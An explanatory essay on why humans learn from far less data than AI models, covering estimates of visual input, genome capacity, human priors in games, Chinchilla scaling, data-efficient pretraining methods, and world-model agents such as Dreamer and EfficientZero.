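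### What comes in through the eyes

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, argues that a child has far more data than the word count suggests, nearly all of it visual. In a 2024 lecture he multiplied the number of fibres in the two optic nerves by a guess at what each one carries, over a four-year-old's waking life:

2 million fibres × 10 bytes per second × 16,000 hours ≈ 1.15 × 10^15 bytes

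A large language model at the time was trained on about 10^13 tokens of text at two bytes each, or 2 × 10^13 bytes. By this calculation, the four-year-old had taken in more than 50 times as much data.

LeCun's guess of 10 bytes per second for each optic nerve fibre is too high. For *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, Koch, McLean and colleagues recorded from guinea pig retinas while showing them motion from natural scenes. They measured seven types of ganglion cell, whose axons form the optic nerve, and found average rates of 6 to 13 bits per second. According to Live Science, the team calculated 875,000 bits per second for the guinea pig's 100,000 ganglion cells and about 10 million for the million or so in a human retina. That is roughly 10 bits per second for each fibre, an eighth of LeCun's figure.

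Both eyes see nearly the same scene, so suppose the second adds only 20% to what the first sends. A 12-year-old has been awake for about 2 × 10^8 seconds.

1 million fibres × 10 bits per second × 1.2 = 1.2 × 10^7 bits per second

1.2 × 10^7 bits per second × 2 × 10^8 seconds = 2.4 × 10^15 bits

The estimate for text uses the 40 trillion training tokens of Llama 4 Scout. A token is about four characters long, and each character adds about one bit of information given the text before it.

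40 trillion tokens × 4 bits = 1.6 × 10^14 bits

The child's visual stream is about 15 times as large as the text if you count the information in each token, but only about four times as large if you count the 16 bits a computer typically uses to store each token.

LeCun now makes the more modest claim that all the text on the internet and everything a four-year-old has seen each come to about 10^14 bytes, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. His original calculation gives this figure for the child if each optic nerve fibre carries one byte per second.

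The amount of visual data also depends on where along the visual pathway you count it. *The restless brain*, a review of the brain's spontaneous activity, gives only 10^6 bits per second leaving the retina and 10^4 reaching the input layer of the visual cortex.

| Rate used | Bits per second | Total by age 12 | Compared with 1.6 × 10^14 bits of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's 10 bytes per fibre | 1.6 × 10^8 | 3.2 × 10^16 bits | 200 times as much |
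| Koch and colleagues' measurements, scaled up | 1.2 × 10^7 | 2.4 × 10^15 bits | 15 times as much |
| *The restless brain*, leaving the retina | 10^6 | 2 × 10^14 bits | about the same |
| *The restless brain*, reaching the visual cortex | 10^4 | 2 × 10^12 bits | one eightieth |

The measured rate is the best supported of the four, though it comes from guinea pigs. None of the four accounts for how repetitive a child's view is, such as seeing the same kitchen every morning. The comparison also leaves out the images and video that frontier models now learn from.

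So if only the number of bits mattered, the senses could plausibly make up for the missing text. Patel replies that blind people are just as intelligent as everyone else. They miss most of the stream that LeCun counted and lack the abilities that depend on seeing, but their general ability to reason is intact. Deaf people who rely on signing and reading also take in far fewer than 200 million words, in Patel's view, and that is enough too. People who are both deaf and blind have learned language and written books with touch as their main source.

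I find it hard to see how a theory based on the sheer volume of sensory data survives this.

Blind children still touch, hear and move things, so their case does less to weaken the idea that experience of the physical world matters. *The Trap of the Three Buckets*, a blog essay on human learning, stresses that children choose their own data. A baby who keeps dropping a spoon is finding out what happens when it lets go, and one such trial can rule out explanations that hours of watching would leave open. A language model does not choose the text it sees during pretraining.

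### What evolution can pass on

If the senses don't explain the gap, perhaps the brain starts out with much of what it needs. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to learn about the world, and on this view a newborn resembles a pretrained model more than an untrained one. But everything evolution passes on through DNA has to fit in the genome. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, and each is one of four possibilities, so it holds two bits:

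3 × 10^9 base pairs × 2 bits = 6 × 10^9 bits = 750 megabytes

Patel gives 3 gigabytes, which assumes a whole byte per base pair. The smaller number strengthens his argument. Only 1 to 2% of the genome codes for proteins, and the genome also has to specify the liver and the immune system. At one byte per parameter, a frontier model with 5 trillion parameters takes up 5 terabytes, almost 7,000 times the capacity of the genome. Storing the strengths of an adult's synapses, estimated earlier at 59 terabytes, would take nearly 80,000 times that capacity. Evolution therefore can't have passed on anything like a finished set of weights.

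Patel thinks people inherit the settings for learning instead, such as what the brain tries to predict and what it finds rewarding. *The Trap of the Three Buckets* objects to treating the genome as a file. It argues that a genome directs a process of growth that also relies on the womb, the body and other people, just as a seed grows into a tree without containing a tiny one. That is a fair description of development, but it doesn't raise the limit on what the genome itself can specify.

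A short prior can still save a lot of data. For example, the assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears takes a line or two to write down, but a learner without it has to discover it separately for every part of the visual field.

Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, tested how much a network can learn with a small amount of built-in structure. They trained it on 868 hours of video from cameras worn by 34 young children, about three months of waking life. The network receives one complete frame and a tenth of the patches from another frame less than half a second later, and predicts the rest. Because the complete frame shows what everything looks like, the network learns to use the patches to infer what has moved.

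Once the network has learned this, the researchers can get answers from it without labelled examples. To find the outline of a cup, they shift one small patch of the cup and see which other pixels the network moves with it. Given a pair of images like those from two eyes, the network judged which of two points was farther away with over 90% accuracy. It also scored close to 100% on nearly every type of short clip in which a hand pushes or lifts objects, while V-JEPA2, a leading video model, did not when trained on the same children's video. A version of the network trained on 132 hours of video from a single child, about two weeks of waking life, did about as well as the full version on most tasks.

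When Aw and colleagues hid patches evenly in both frames, the results got much worse, so much of the network's performance came from the design. They argue that a design like this is compact enough for a genome to specify, while the knowledge comes from experience. Their network is still far from matching a toddler. It learns no words, its predictions blur when the future is uncertain, and the researchers didn't test whether it represents hidden objects as still existing. They also wrote the procedures for extracting information from it themselves, and can only suggest that evolution wired something similar into the brain.

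### Taking away what players already know

Adults bring years of experience to a new task, in addition to what they inherited genetically. A teenager who learns to drive in about 20 hours has already spent 16 years watching things move. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much this kind of knowledge helps players by altering a game so that they couldn't use it.

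Researchers built a simple game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and monsters, picks up a key and takes it to a door. They gave players no instructions. They then made versions that changed how the game looked, or occasionally how it responded, but kept the shortest route and the reward the same. A different group of 120 people played each version.

| Version of the game | Average time | Average deaths |
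|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 minutes | 6 |
| Plain blocks replace the objects | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Textures fill the empty space, hiding where you can walk or climb | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as a coin for a monster | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| As with the textures, but no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
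| Plain blocks hidden among many decoys | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| All the visual cues hidden together | 20 minutes | 40 |

In the original game nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door, but with plain blocks only 42 of the 120 players did. The most valuable knowledge was very general. Players lost more time when they couldn't tell which parts of the screen were objects, or couldn't assume that things that look alike behave alike, than when they didn't know what a particular object was. In the hardest version they wandered almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the route. So many people quit that the researchers more than doubled the pay, and the 20-minute average may therefore be too low.

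To compare people with a learning program, the team used a smaller game, because the main one was too hard for the program. People finished the smaller game in about 3,000 actions, or 6,500 when new textures hid what things were. The program took about 4 million either way. Hiding meanings, objects or walkable surfaces made no significant difference to the program, because it had no prior knowledge of them. But it needed nearly twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked alike. The researchers attributed this to its convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole image and so has a built-in assumption that similar things look alike.

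Prior knowledge explains part of the gap, but much of it remains. On the small game, people needed about 1,300 times fewer actions than the program, and new textures cut that to about 600 times. Hiding every visual cue made people 11 times slower on the main game. If it did the same on the small one, they would need about 33,000 actions, still some 120 times fewer than the program. Prior knowledge also explains part of the remaining gap, because the players still knew that things fall and that the left arrow key moves you left. When the researchers reversed gravity and scrambled the keys as well, they struggled to finish the game themselves, even after playing hundreds of rounds of an earlier version. Another part of the gap is due to the program's age, since it dates from 2017 and later programs need far less practice.

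The experiment can't distinguish between what the players inherited through evolution and what they had learned since birth, including from other video games. Dubey and colleagues point out that infants acquire the most useful assumptions first. Babies have a basic notion of objects by two months and start to group things by similarity at three to five months, but recognise individual objects quickly and accurately only at about 18 to 24 months. This sequence is equally consistent with an inborn head start and with fast early learning.

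Good priors can also mislead. In another small game, 30 people saw a princess, assumed that she was the goal and walked straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random found hidden rewards and scored almost four times as much as the people did.

Tsividis and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, gave a machine some of the knowledge that Dubey's team had taken away from people. Their agent starts with general notions of objects, physics, other agents and goals. It uses them to work out the rules of each new game and then plans with those rules. It learned Atari-style games nearly as fast as people do.

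Together the two experiments are good evidence that much of human speed on such games comes from what players already know, since removing that knowledge slows people down and adding it speeds machines up. They are weaker evidence about deep learning, because the agent's designers wrote its basic concepts by hand and chose ones that suit this sort of game. Nobody has a comparable list for cooking or contract law, so a general learner would have to acquire those concepts from data, which leaves open the original question of how much data it needs.

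### Learning one more skill

In his best argument, Patel grants that pretraining on trillions of tokens may merely give a model the priors that people get from evolution and childhood. The model should then learn its next skill about as easily as an educated adult, who doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language. Instead, Patel writes, AI companies hire at least hundreds of experts for each skill they want to add, to produce example answers, write marking schemes and explain their reasoning. He mentions job listings for specialists who turn old documents into polished Word files and for lawyers who draft realistic securities filings.

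Reinforcement learning widens the gap. A student might work through a textbook problem once or twice, while a model may attempt each training problem hundreds or thousands of times. The model also has to get some of those attempts right before it can learn from them, which is one reason companies need the experts' examples.

The usual answer is that sample efficiency should be judged by how trained models learn from their prompts, which requires no change to their weights. A frontier model can often use an unfamiliar programming library after reading the documentation once, or pick up a new notation from a single example. Similarly, a child who already knows about animals and stripes can hear the word "zebra" once and use it from then on, because the child needs only the label. By this measure, a trained model can be about as sample efficient as a person. It needed large amounts of data earlier,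 during training, because it had no useful concepts to relate new information to.

That answer works well for small additions to what a model already knows, but less well for Patel's examples, where the aim is to do a whole job reliably, including the parts nobody wrote down. What a model learns from a prompt also disappears when the session ends, unless something saves it as notes or feeds it back into training. A lawyer writing a hundredth filing, by contrast, draws on the previous 99. Tests such as ARC-AGI-3, which puts a model into unfamiliar games without instructions, measure more directly how well it can learn when documentation is missing.

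Patel's evidence from job listings also has a weakness. The listings show how much expert data companies buy, but companies would buy plenty even if a model could reach a passable level with a tenth of it, because customers want more than a passable level and one purchase improves every copy of the model. Patel accepts that companies can afford the waste because all the copies benefit. Nobody would train a person who had to read every public repository on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer, but a company can spread the same expense over billions of sessions. This works for common tasks that a company can prepare for in advance, but much less well in jobs where the problems keep changing, and Patel counts software engineering among those.

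## Whether larger models or more computation can replace data

A brain has perhaps twenty times as many synapses as a frontier model has parameters, and larger models generally need less data to reach a given level of performance. Brain size might therefore help explain why people learn from so little data. Under the standard formula for how language models improve with size and data, a larger size could usually reduce the data needed by a factor of ten at most.

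### The most that size can save

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens of text. A simple formula fitted the results. Researchers call it the Chinchilla law, after a model that the team went on to train:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, each used once. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^a is the extra loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss due to limited data. The constants A and B set how large these two terms are, and the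 exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, corrected the constants. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the training runs from a published chart, reading each run's loss from the colour of its dot. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and its constants imply that training on about 70 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation. The corrected constants give about 20, which matches the ratio Hoffmann's team had used for Chinchilla itself.

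| Fit | E | A | a | B | b | Most that size can save |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 | 8.5-fold |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 | 7.1-fold |

The last column follows from the exponents alone. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so a fixed budget fixes the product of N and D. At the best split between them, making the model 1% larger and the dataset 1% smaller leaves the loss unchanged, which requires:

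a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b, or A/N^a = (b/a) × B/D^b

Now let the model grow without limit. The size term vanishes, and the dataset can shrink from D to some smaller D′ until the data term alone makes up the whole of the old loss above E:

B/D′^b = A/N^a + B/D^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b

D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text, or 20 per parameter. With the corrected constants, an infinitely large model would still need about 190 billion tokens to match its performance. A more realistic twentyfold increase in the size of a compute-optimal model, roughly the step from a frontier model to a brain, would cut the data needed for the same performance to about a quarter.

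Frontier models learn from at least 75,000 times as many words as a person does, so a factor of four or eight hardly matters. Starting from the person's data leads to the same conclusion. The 200 million words a person might take in by adulthood are about 270 million tokens. With that much data (D), the data term alone is 1.7, so even an infinitely large model would have a loss of about 3.5, compared with just under 2.0 for Chinchilla. A loss of 3.5 is equivalent to choosing the next token from 34 equally likely ones, while Chinchilla's loss is equivalent to choosing from 7. Patel makes this argument in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, using a round factor of ten, and concludes that people must be on "a different scaling curve altogether".

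### Where that argument is weak

The calculation starts from a model with the best balance of size and data, but many real models are far from that balance. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) note in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that companies often train small models on as many as 2,000 tokens per parameter, because small models are cheaper to run. Much of that data makes up for the model's small size, so enlarging it would save more data. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 16 trillion tokens, the corrected constants give a saving of about 175-fold. That is far more than Patel's factor of ten, though it would still leave a gap of several hundred-fold.

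The law's form is also questionable. Because it adds the two terms, it predicts that an extra billion tokens lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this on two large sets of training runs and found that it fails, especially where size and data are badly out of balance, as they are in the brain. Increasing both together helps more than the law predicts. They got a much better fit by raising the sum of the two terms to a power k, between 0.31 and 0.45 on their main datasets. This barely affects Patel's argument, because two models with the same loss also have the same sum, so k drops out of the derivation. The exponents fitted in *Skaling* give a maximum saving of between 2.6-fold and 8.6-fold.

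A third problem, which is harder to fix, is that the law predicts loss, not skill. A person never reaches Chinchilla's loss, yet can do many things that Chinchilla can't. Patel's calculation therefore shows that models of this kind can't reach their present loss just by growing if they train on only as much text as a person encounters, but it leaves open how much less data a person needs for the same skill, because nobody has a comparable law for skill.

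The constants also describe one architecture trained in one way. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the advice on balancing size and data holds up when the analysis changes. But a better training method could lower B or raise b, and researchers have recently put much more effort into finding one.

### Reading the same text again

The simplest way to use more computation on a fixed dataset is to train on it several times, with each pass called an epoch. In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that training for up to four epochs is nearly as good as training on the same amount of new text, but the benefit of further epochs falls quickly.

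In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) measured how the value of repeated training data depends on model size. They trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters and replaced D in the Chinchilla law with D + ηD′, where D′ is the number of repeated tokens and η is the value of each one relative to a fresh token. As the data is repeated more times, the total value of the repetition levels off at a ceiling, which is lower for larger models. By their fit, endless repetition for a 600-million-parameter model with 20 tokens per parameter is worth at most as much as adding fresh text four times the size of the original dataset. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the limit is only about 0.6 times the size of the dataset. This second figure is very rough because it is for a model more than 100 times larger than any they trained.

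If this holds, the four-epoch rule is right only for models of around 3 billion parameters, and the largest models should repeat their data less. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) also found that larger models should take fewer passes over a dataset of fixed size, but that the best number of passes hardly changes when the dataset grows along with the model, which is how companies usually scale up. Neither result supports the idea that a larger model learns more from each extra pass.

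### Unlimited computation on a human share of text

Kim and colleagues trained models with no limit on computation but only 200 million tokens of web text. This is about 150 million words, close to what a person takes in while growing up. The usual methods soon stopped working. After too many passes over the text, a model starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting new text. Larger models memorise more easily, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

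The main remedy was weight decay, an old method that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, which makes memorising harder. Most developers had kept the same setting since GPT-3. Kim and colleagues found that the best setting for their largest models was about 30 times stronger, and with it the loss kept falling as models grew. They then trained several models on the same text from different random starting points and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling. Three 300-million-parameter models together did better than the researchers' estimate for a single model of infinite size.

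The paper's headline result, that this approach needs 5.17 times less data than the usual one, is an extrapolation to infinitely many models of infinite size. The best ensemble in its experiments, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, needed 3.75 times less. To avoid running many models, one can train a single small model to imitate the ensemble. Such a model kept 83% of the improvement from an ensemble of eight.

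They also used the approach to improve an existing 3-billion-parameter model's mathematics. Eight copies, each trained on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, averaged 40.6% on three tests when combined. A single model trained in the original way on all 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. The approach therefore reduced the data needed more than 17-fold, although some of the reduction came from using a smaller batch size, the number of examples processed between updates.

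Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, went further, with 100 million tokens and up to 960 passes in total. They saved a copy of the model every two passes and trained each new copy partly to imitate the one before. They then combined the copies, giving more weight to those that worked well together on text they hadn't trained on. This matched plain training on 12.9 times as much data. An ordinary ensemble already matched plain training on about 10 times as much, so most of the 12.9 comes from the choice of baseline, and the figure isn't comparable with Kim's. The final system answered 49% of the questions correctly in ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test of school science. That is a real improvement for a model trained on so little text, but most ten-year-olds know more science after hearing less language.

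A person couldn't learn this way either. Going over 100 million tokens 960 times would mean reading 96 billion tokens, or about 72 billion words. At three words a second, that would take 760 years without sleep. In the comments on a LessWrong essay about sample efficiency, Byrnes says he thinks replay takes the place of fresh experience in people rather than adding to it, because someone replaying a memory isn't paying attention to anything new. Another commenter suggested that the brain might rehearse unconsciously and much faster than real time, but Byrnes found that implausible.

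Time can limit training because the steps must run one after another, and more chips can't always shorten the sequence. According to *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), the best possible result on a fixed dataset can take prohibitively many steps, so a company with a deadline has to accept a worse result.

### Making new training data

Developers can generate new text instead of training on the same text repeatedly. Yang and colleagues introduced one way to do this in 2025, called synthetic bootstrapped pretraining. Ordinary training treats each document separately, so it doesn't directly teach a model that two documents express the same idea. Their method finds pairs of similar documents in the training set, trains a model to write one document of a pair when given the other, and uses that model to produce new documents for training. They tested it on models with 3 and 6 billion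 parameters, using up to a trillion tokens. It did better than repeating the original text, and on question-answering tests it achieved up to about 60% of the improvement that came from having 20 times as much unique text.

In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026), a language model rewrote each of 164,000 web documents 32 times in the style of Wikipedia. A small model trained on a mixture of the originals and rewrites needed 1.48 times less real text. Splitting each document into pieces and inserting an explanation of how each piece leads to the next raised that factor to 1.80. But Llama 3.1 8B, the model that wrote the synthetic text, was trained on trillions of tokens, so some of the saving may come from that much larger dataset. The team argues that this doesn't explain all of the saving.

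Training can also start with data that contains no language. Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change step by step according to a rule. Each grid had a different random rule, so the model could predict the next step only by inferring the rule from earlier steps. After about 160 million tokens of this warm-up, the model learned from ordinary text about 1.5 times faster and reached up to 6% lower perplexity, another measure of how badly a model predicts. The grids worked better than a warm-up on ten times as much web text. If a few abstract habits could replace that much text, evolution might have given people something similar.

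Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) then repeated the experiment in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*. They got a 5.4% improvement with the original settings. But when they changed only the size of the random numbers that the token representations start from, the model trained without grids improved by 9%, and the advantage of the grids disappeared. With a fixed amount of computation, using part of it on grids never gave better predictions than using all of it on text, even when this meant training repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. Models also quickly lost the ability to predict the grids once training moved on to language.

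Part of the original claim held up, because the warm-up still helped when it was added to the normal training and the model had only 50 or 100 million tokens of text. By a billion tokens the benefit was gone. This fits the idea that a short, general prior matters most for a learner with very little data, such as a child.

Diffusion language models, which learn by filling in hidden words anywhere in a passage, seemed to get more out of repeated text than ordinary models do. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that most of this advantage came from using too little weight decay in the ordinary models. With enough weight decay, ordinary models did about as well as diffusion models. Hiding some of the input during ordinary training still helped a little, about as much as having 1.3 times as much data.

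Researchers can also spend more computation on each token by running it through the same layers several times. In *Mixture-of-Loops Transformer* (2026), such a model with about 700 million parameters needed 233 billion training tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 400 billion.

| Method | Unique text in the experiment | Data saved |
|---|---|---|
| Also training on partly hidden input | 200–400 million tokens | 1.3-fold |
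| Rewriting each document 32 times | 200 million tokens | 1.48-fold |
| Running tokens through layers repeatedly | 400 billion tokens | 1.7-fold |
| Inserting explanations into documents | 200 million tokens | 1.80-fold |
| Five large models with strong weight decay | 200 million tokens | 3.75-fold |
| The same, extrapolated to infinity | 200 million tokens | 5.17-fold |

If the best of these gains multiplied perfectly, ensembling at its theoretical limit, inserted explanations, repeated layers and hidden input would together reduce the data needed about 21-fold (5.17 × 1.80 × 1.7 × 1.3). Some of these methods combine, but nobody has shown that all of them would, and most of the evidence comes from models hundreds or thousands of times smaller than frontier models. Kim's team expects its savings to persist with more data, while Qin's results suggest that the benefit of repetition shrinks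 as models grow.

### When text runs short

Developers had little reason to use such methods while new text was plentiful. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the amount of web text grows about 3% a year, while the computation spent on pretraining grows about fourfold. At 20 tokens per parameter, a fourfold increase in computation requires a model twice as large and twice as much text. Demand for text therefore doubles every year while the supply hardly changes.

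GPT-6 Astra's training took nearly 10^27 FLOP. The best split of that much computation would be a model with 2.9 trillion parameters and 58 trillion tokens:

6 × (2.9 × 10^12) × (58 × 10^12) ≈ 10^27 FLOP

FineWeb, a widely used collection of cleaned English web pages, has more than 18.5 trillion tokens, according to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026). The largest runs could therefore already use about three times as much text as FineWeb contains. Other languages, books, code and private documents add a lot, but exactly how much makes little difference because demand keeps doubling. Demand would reach a usable total of ten times FineWeb in less than two years, and a total of a hundred times FineWeb in about five.

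These dates could be later, because a growing share of training computation goes into reinforcement learning, which uses little new text. They could also be earlier, because companies that want small, cheap models train them on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

### Economic choice or a different curve

The LessWrong essay that Byrnes was answering argues that most of the gap between people and machines comes from incentives and unfair comparisons. Companies pay for computation and get text almost free, so they train models that are small for the amount of text they are trained on. By contrast, an animal's lifetime limits how much it can experience, but a species can evolve more synapses if it can get enough food to support them. On this view, the brain is a huge network with a tiny dataset because that was the best use of the available resources.

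The 960 passes in *q0* took about 10^21 FLOP and were worth 1.3 billion fresh tokens. The same computation could have trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 58 billion fresh tokens, about 45 times as many. No company would choose the repeated passes while it could get that much fresh text. Weight decay, a neglected setting, turned out to matter a lot once somebody had a reason to tune it, and there may well be more savings that nobody has looked for.

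But this only explains why companies haven't done better, and the essay also needs to show that they could. Model size accounts for a factor of about ten, or somewhat over a hundred for the most heavily trained small models. Known methods of using more computation to learn from less data might add another factor of ten or twenty, but part of that overlaps with the gain from size. The rest would have to come from what people know before they start learning and from differences in how data is counted for people and models. Both matter, but nobody has measured them well enough to say they cover a factor of thousands.

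Machine-learning researcher Albert Gu disagrees in *More learning, less data*. He thinks the field ignored the gap because scaling worked so well, and that people prove a more efficient algorithm, objective or architecture exists. Byrnes agrees that something is missing. He concedes that the idea of the brain as an enormous language model is "a story that hangs together", but thinks it is wrong. Brains keep learning throughout life, for example, and the cortex's circuits look nothing like the layers of a language model.

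The case for a different scaling curve is stronger than the case for a brain-sized model, and changing the curve needn't require very exotic methods. Kim's methods shifted it using decades-old techniques, but didn't make it steeper. The fitted exponents for data were nearly the same with the old and new methods, 0.23 to 0.24, so the new methods save about the same fraction of the data at every scale. Closing a many-thousandfold gap would take a far larger shift than any so far, or a method that learns more from each additional token.

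The two sides also disagree about how much computation such a method would need. The LessWrong essay predicts that improving data efficiency will take steadily more computation as researchers use up the easy improvements. Byrnes expects the brain's algorithm to need less data and less computation. Most methods tested so far fit the essay's prediction, since they use less text but do more computation on each piece of it. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) reports a partial exception, in which repeating layers can also lower total computation if the ordinary model would otherwise have trained on far more text than its size warrants.

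## Learning a world model and planning with it

An agent that acts, such as a robot or a game player, can learn a world model and practise inside it, which takes more computation but less data. Practising this way reduces the need for real attempts, which take time and may break something.

### How imagined practice works

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, an agent that learns this way. An encoder network first compresses each image the agent sees into a short code, z, because even a 64-by-64-pixel colour image contains 12,288 numbers, most of which don't matter for the next move. A single image of a ball doesn't show which way the ball is moving, so another network keeps a running summary, h, of everything that has happened so far. Together, h and z make up the agent's state.

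Next, the model learns to use the previous state and action to update h and predict the next z before the image arrives. The encoder then computes z from the image, and training reduces the difference between the two. The model also learns to predict the reward and whether the game continues, and to reconstruct the image from the state. Without reconstruction, the encoder could give every image the same z, which would be easy to predict but would carry no information about the image.

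To practise, the agent takes a moment from its stored experience and imagines a 16-step rollout from there, with its policy choosing the actions. It can return to the same moment many times and try different actions each time, so it gets a lot of practice from a little real play.

Sixteen steps are often too few to show whether a decision was good. A network called the critic therefore estimates how much reward will follow from any given state. The agent scores each imagined step by working backwards from the end of the rollout:

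R_t = r_t + γ × c_t × ((1 − λ) × v_t + λ × R_(t+1))

Here r is the predicted reward, v is the critic's estimate, and c is 1 while the game continues and 0 once it ends. The number λ sets the weight of imagined rewards later in the rollout relative to the critic's estimate. The discount γ is 0.997, so a reward 333 steps away counts for more than a third as much as an immediate one. Training makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than the critic predicted.

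The improved policy then plays the real game again, and the new experience is used to improve the model. This step is hard to skip because a better policy reaches situations that the old one never saw. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, notes that a simulator that is no longer trained fails most often in those situations.

### Learning Minecraft from recordings

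DreamerV3 trains its policy on sequences predicted by its world model, but during play the policy picks each action without looking ahead. Hafner and colleagues used the same settings for more than 150 tasks, including Atari games, mazes and simulated robots, and DreamerV3 generally did better than algorithms that experts had tuned for each kind of task. Larger versions scored higher and needed less real interaction to learn a task.

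DreamerV3 was also the first program to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, without human examples. To get a diamond in the game's random world of blocks, the player has to gather wood, make tools, mine stone and iron, and dig deep underground. DreamerV3 trained for 100 million steps, which is 58 days of nonstop play at the game's usual 20 steps a second. Experienced players take about 20 minutes to find a diamond, though they already know the game. So having a world model doesn't by itself make an agent learn as quickly as a person.

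A related agent, DayDreamer, used the same method on physical robots, according to *Physical AI* (2026). But a half-trained robot can be dangerous, and somebody has to reset the scene after every attempt. It would be safer to learn from recordings and let the robot act only once it is competent.

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, tried this in Minecraft with an agent called Dreamer 4. The agent learned from 2,541 hours of recordings of paid players, which included the video and every mouse movement and key press. It did not play the real game until the researchers tested it.

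One network with 400 million parameters compresses the video, and another with 1.6 billion predicts what comes next from the earlier frames and actions. The researchers then trained this second network to predict what the players did and when they completed any of 20 tasks, which gave them a policy that imitated people and a way to score it. Finally, they ran the policy inside the model and reinforced the actions that turned out better than expected. A penalty for straying too far from the imitation policy kept the agent's behaviour reasonable.

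In 1,000 test games of an hour each, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time and an iron pickaxe 29% of the time. It found a diamond in 0.7% of games, which no earlier agent had done after learning only from recordings. OpenAI's VPT, which imitated 270,000 hours of YouTube videos, rarely got further than making sticks. Another agent trained by imitation, built on Google's Gemma 3 vision-language model, made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games.

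Dreamer 4 had some of its advantage before it practiced in imagination. A policy that only imitated people did better when it started from the world model than when it started from Gemma 3, although Gemma 3 had trained on far more data. Practice in imagination then raised success rates further, most of all for the hardest items.

The researchers made the test easier by giving the agent its subtasks in the right order, so it didn't have to work out that mining a diamond requires an iron pickaxe. The world model can use only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason. Still, a person playing inside the model could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat. In the best earlier Minecraft model, five worked. When the player placed a few blocks, that earlier model tended to fill in large structures that nobody had built.

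Dreamer 4 also needed few examples of actions to learn their effects. Hafner and colleagues trained versions on all the video but with the mouse and keyboard records for only some of it. On one measure of image accuracy, 100 hours of these records improved prediction 85% as much as the full records did, and on another they improved it just as much. With 10 hours, the figures were 53% and 75%. The model could also predict the effects of actions fairly well in two regions of the game that look very different from the rest, for which the training data included video but no actions.

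If this holds outside Minecraft, most of an agent's knowledge of the world could come from watching. The internet has an enormous amount of video with no record of the actions behind it. Infants also watch for months before they can do much.

### Searching before each move

An agent can also use its world model to compare options before every move. Whether it does this or trains a policy in imagination doesn't depend much on the kind of model. *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (2026) describes one design used to plan moves in Flappy Bird and to train a policy on imagined play in Atari Boxing.

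Chess and Go programs have long searched ahead using exact rules that programmers gave them. DeepMind's MuZero, published in 2020, instead learned to predict what it needed for the search. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a descendant of MuZero that learns from much less play.

At each decision, EfficientZero V2 encodes the screen and samples several possible actions, mostly ones to which its policy gives high probability. The model predicts what would follow from each. The agent scores each predicted sequence by adding up its predicted rewards and the estimated value of its final state. After simulating every action a few times, the search drops the lower-scoring half and repeats this with the rest until one action is left.

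The agent then makes that move, and training adjusts the policy towards it so that the next search starts from better suggestions. The agent also uses its current model to search again from moments in its past experience. On simulated robots, each search uses 32 imagined states, while TD-MPC2, a competing planner, predicts 9,216 to do about as well.

MuZero's model learned only to predict rewards, values and good moves. The first EfficientZero, published in 2021, also trained its model to make the predicted next state match the encoding of the actual next screen. Rewards may be rare, but a new screen arrives at every step, so the model learns far more from the same amount of play. After two hours of play on Atari games, MuZero averaged 0.56 times the human score and EfficientZero 1.95 times. Wang and colleagues attribute EfficientZero's success to this extra training signal.

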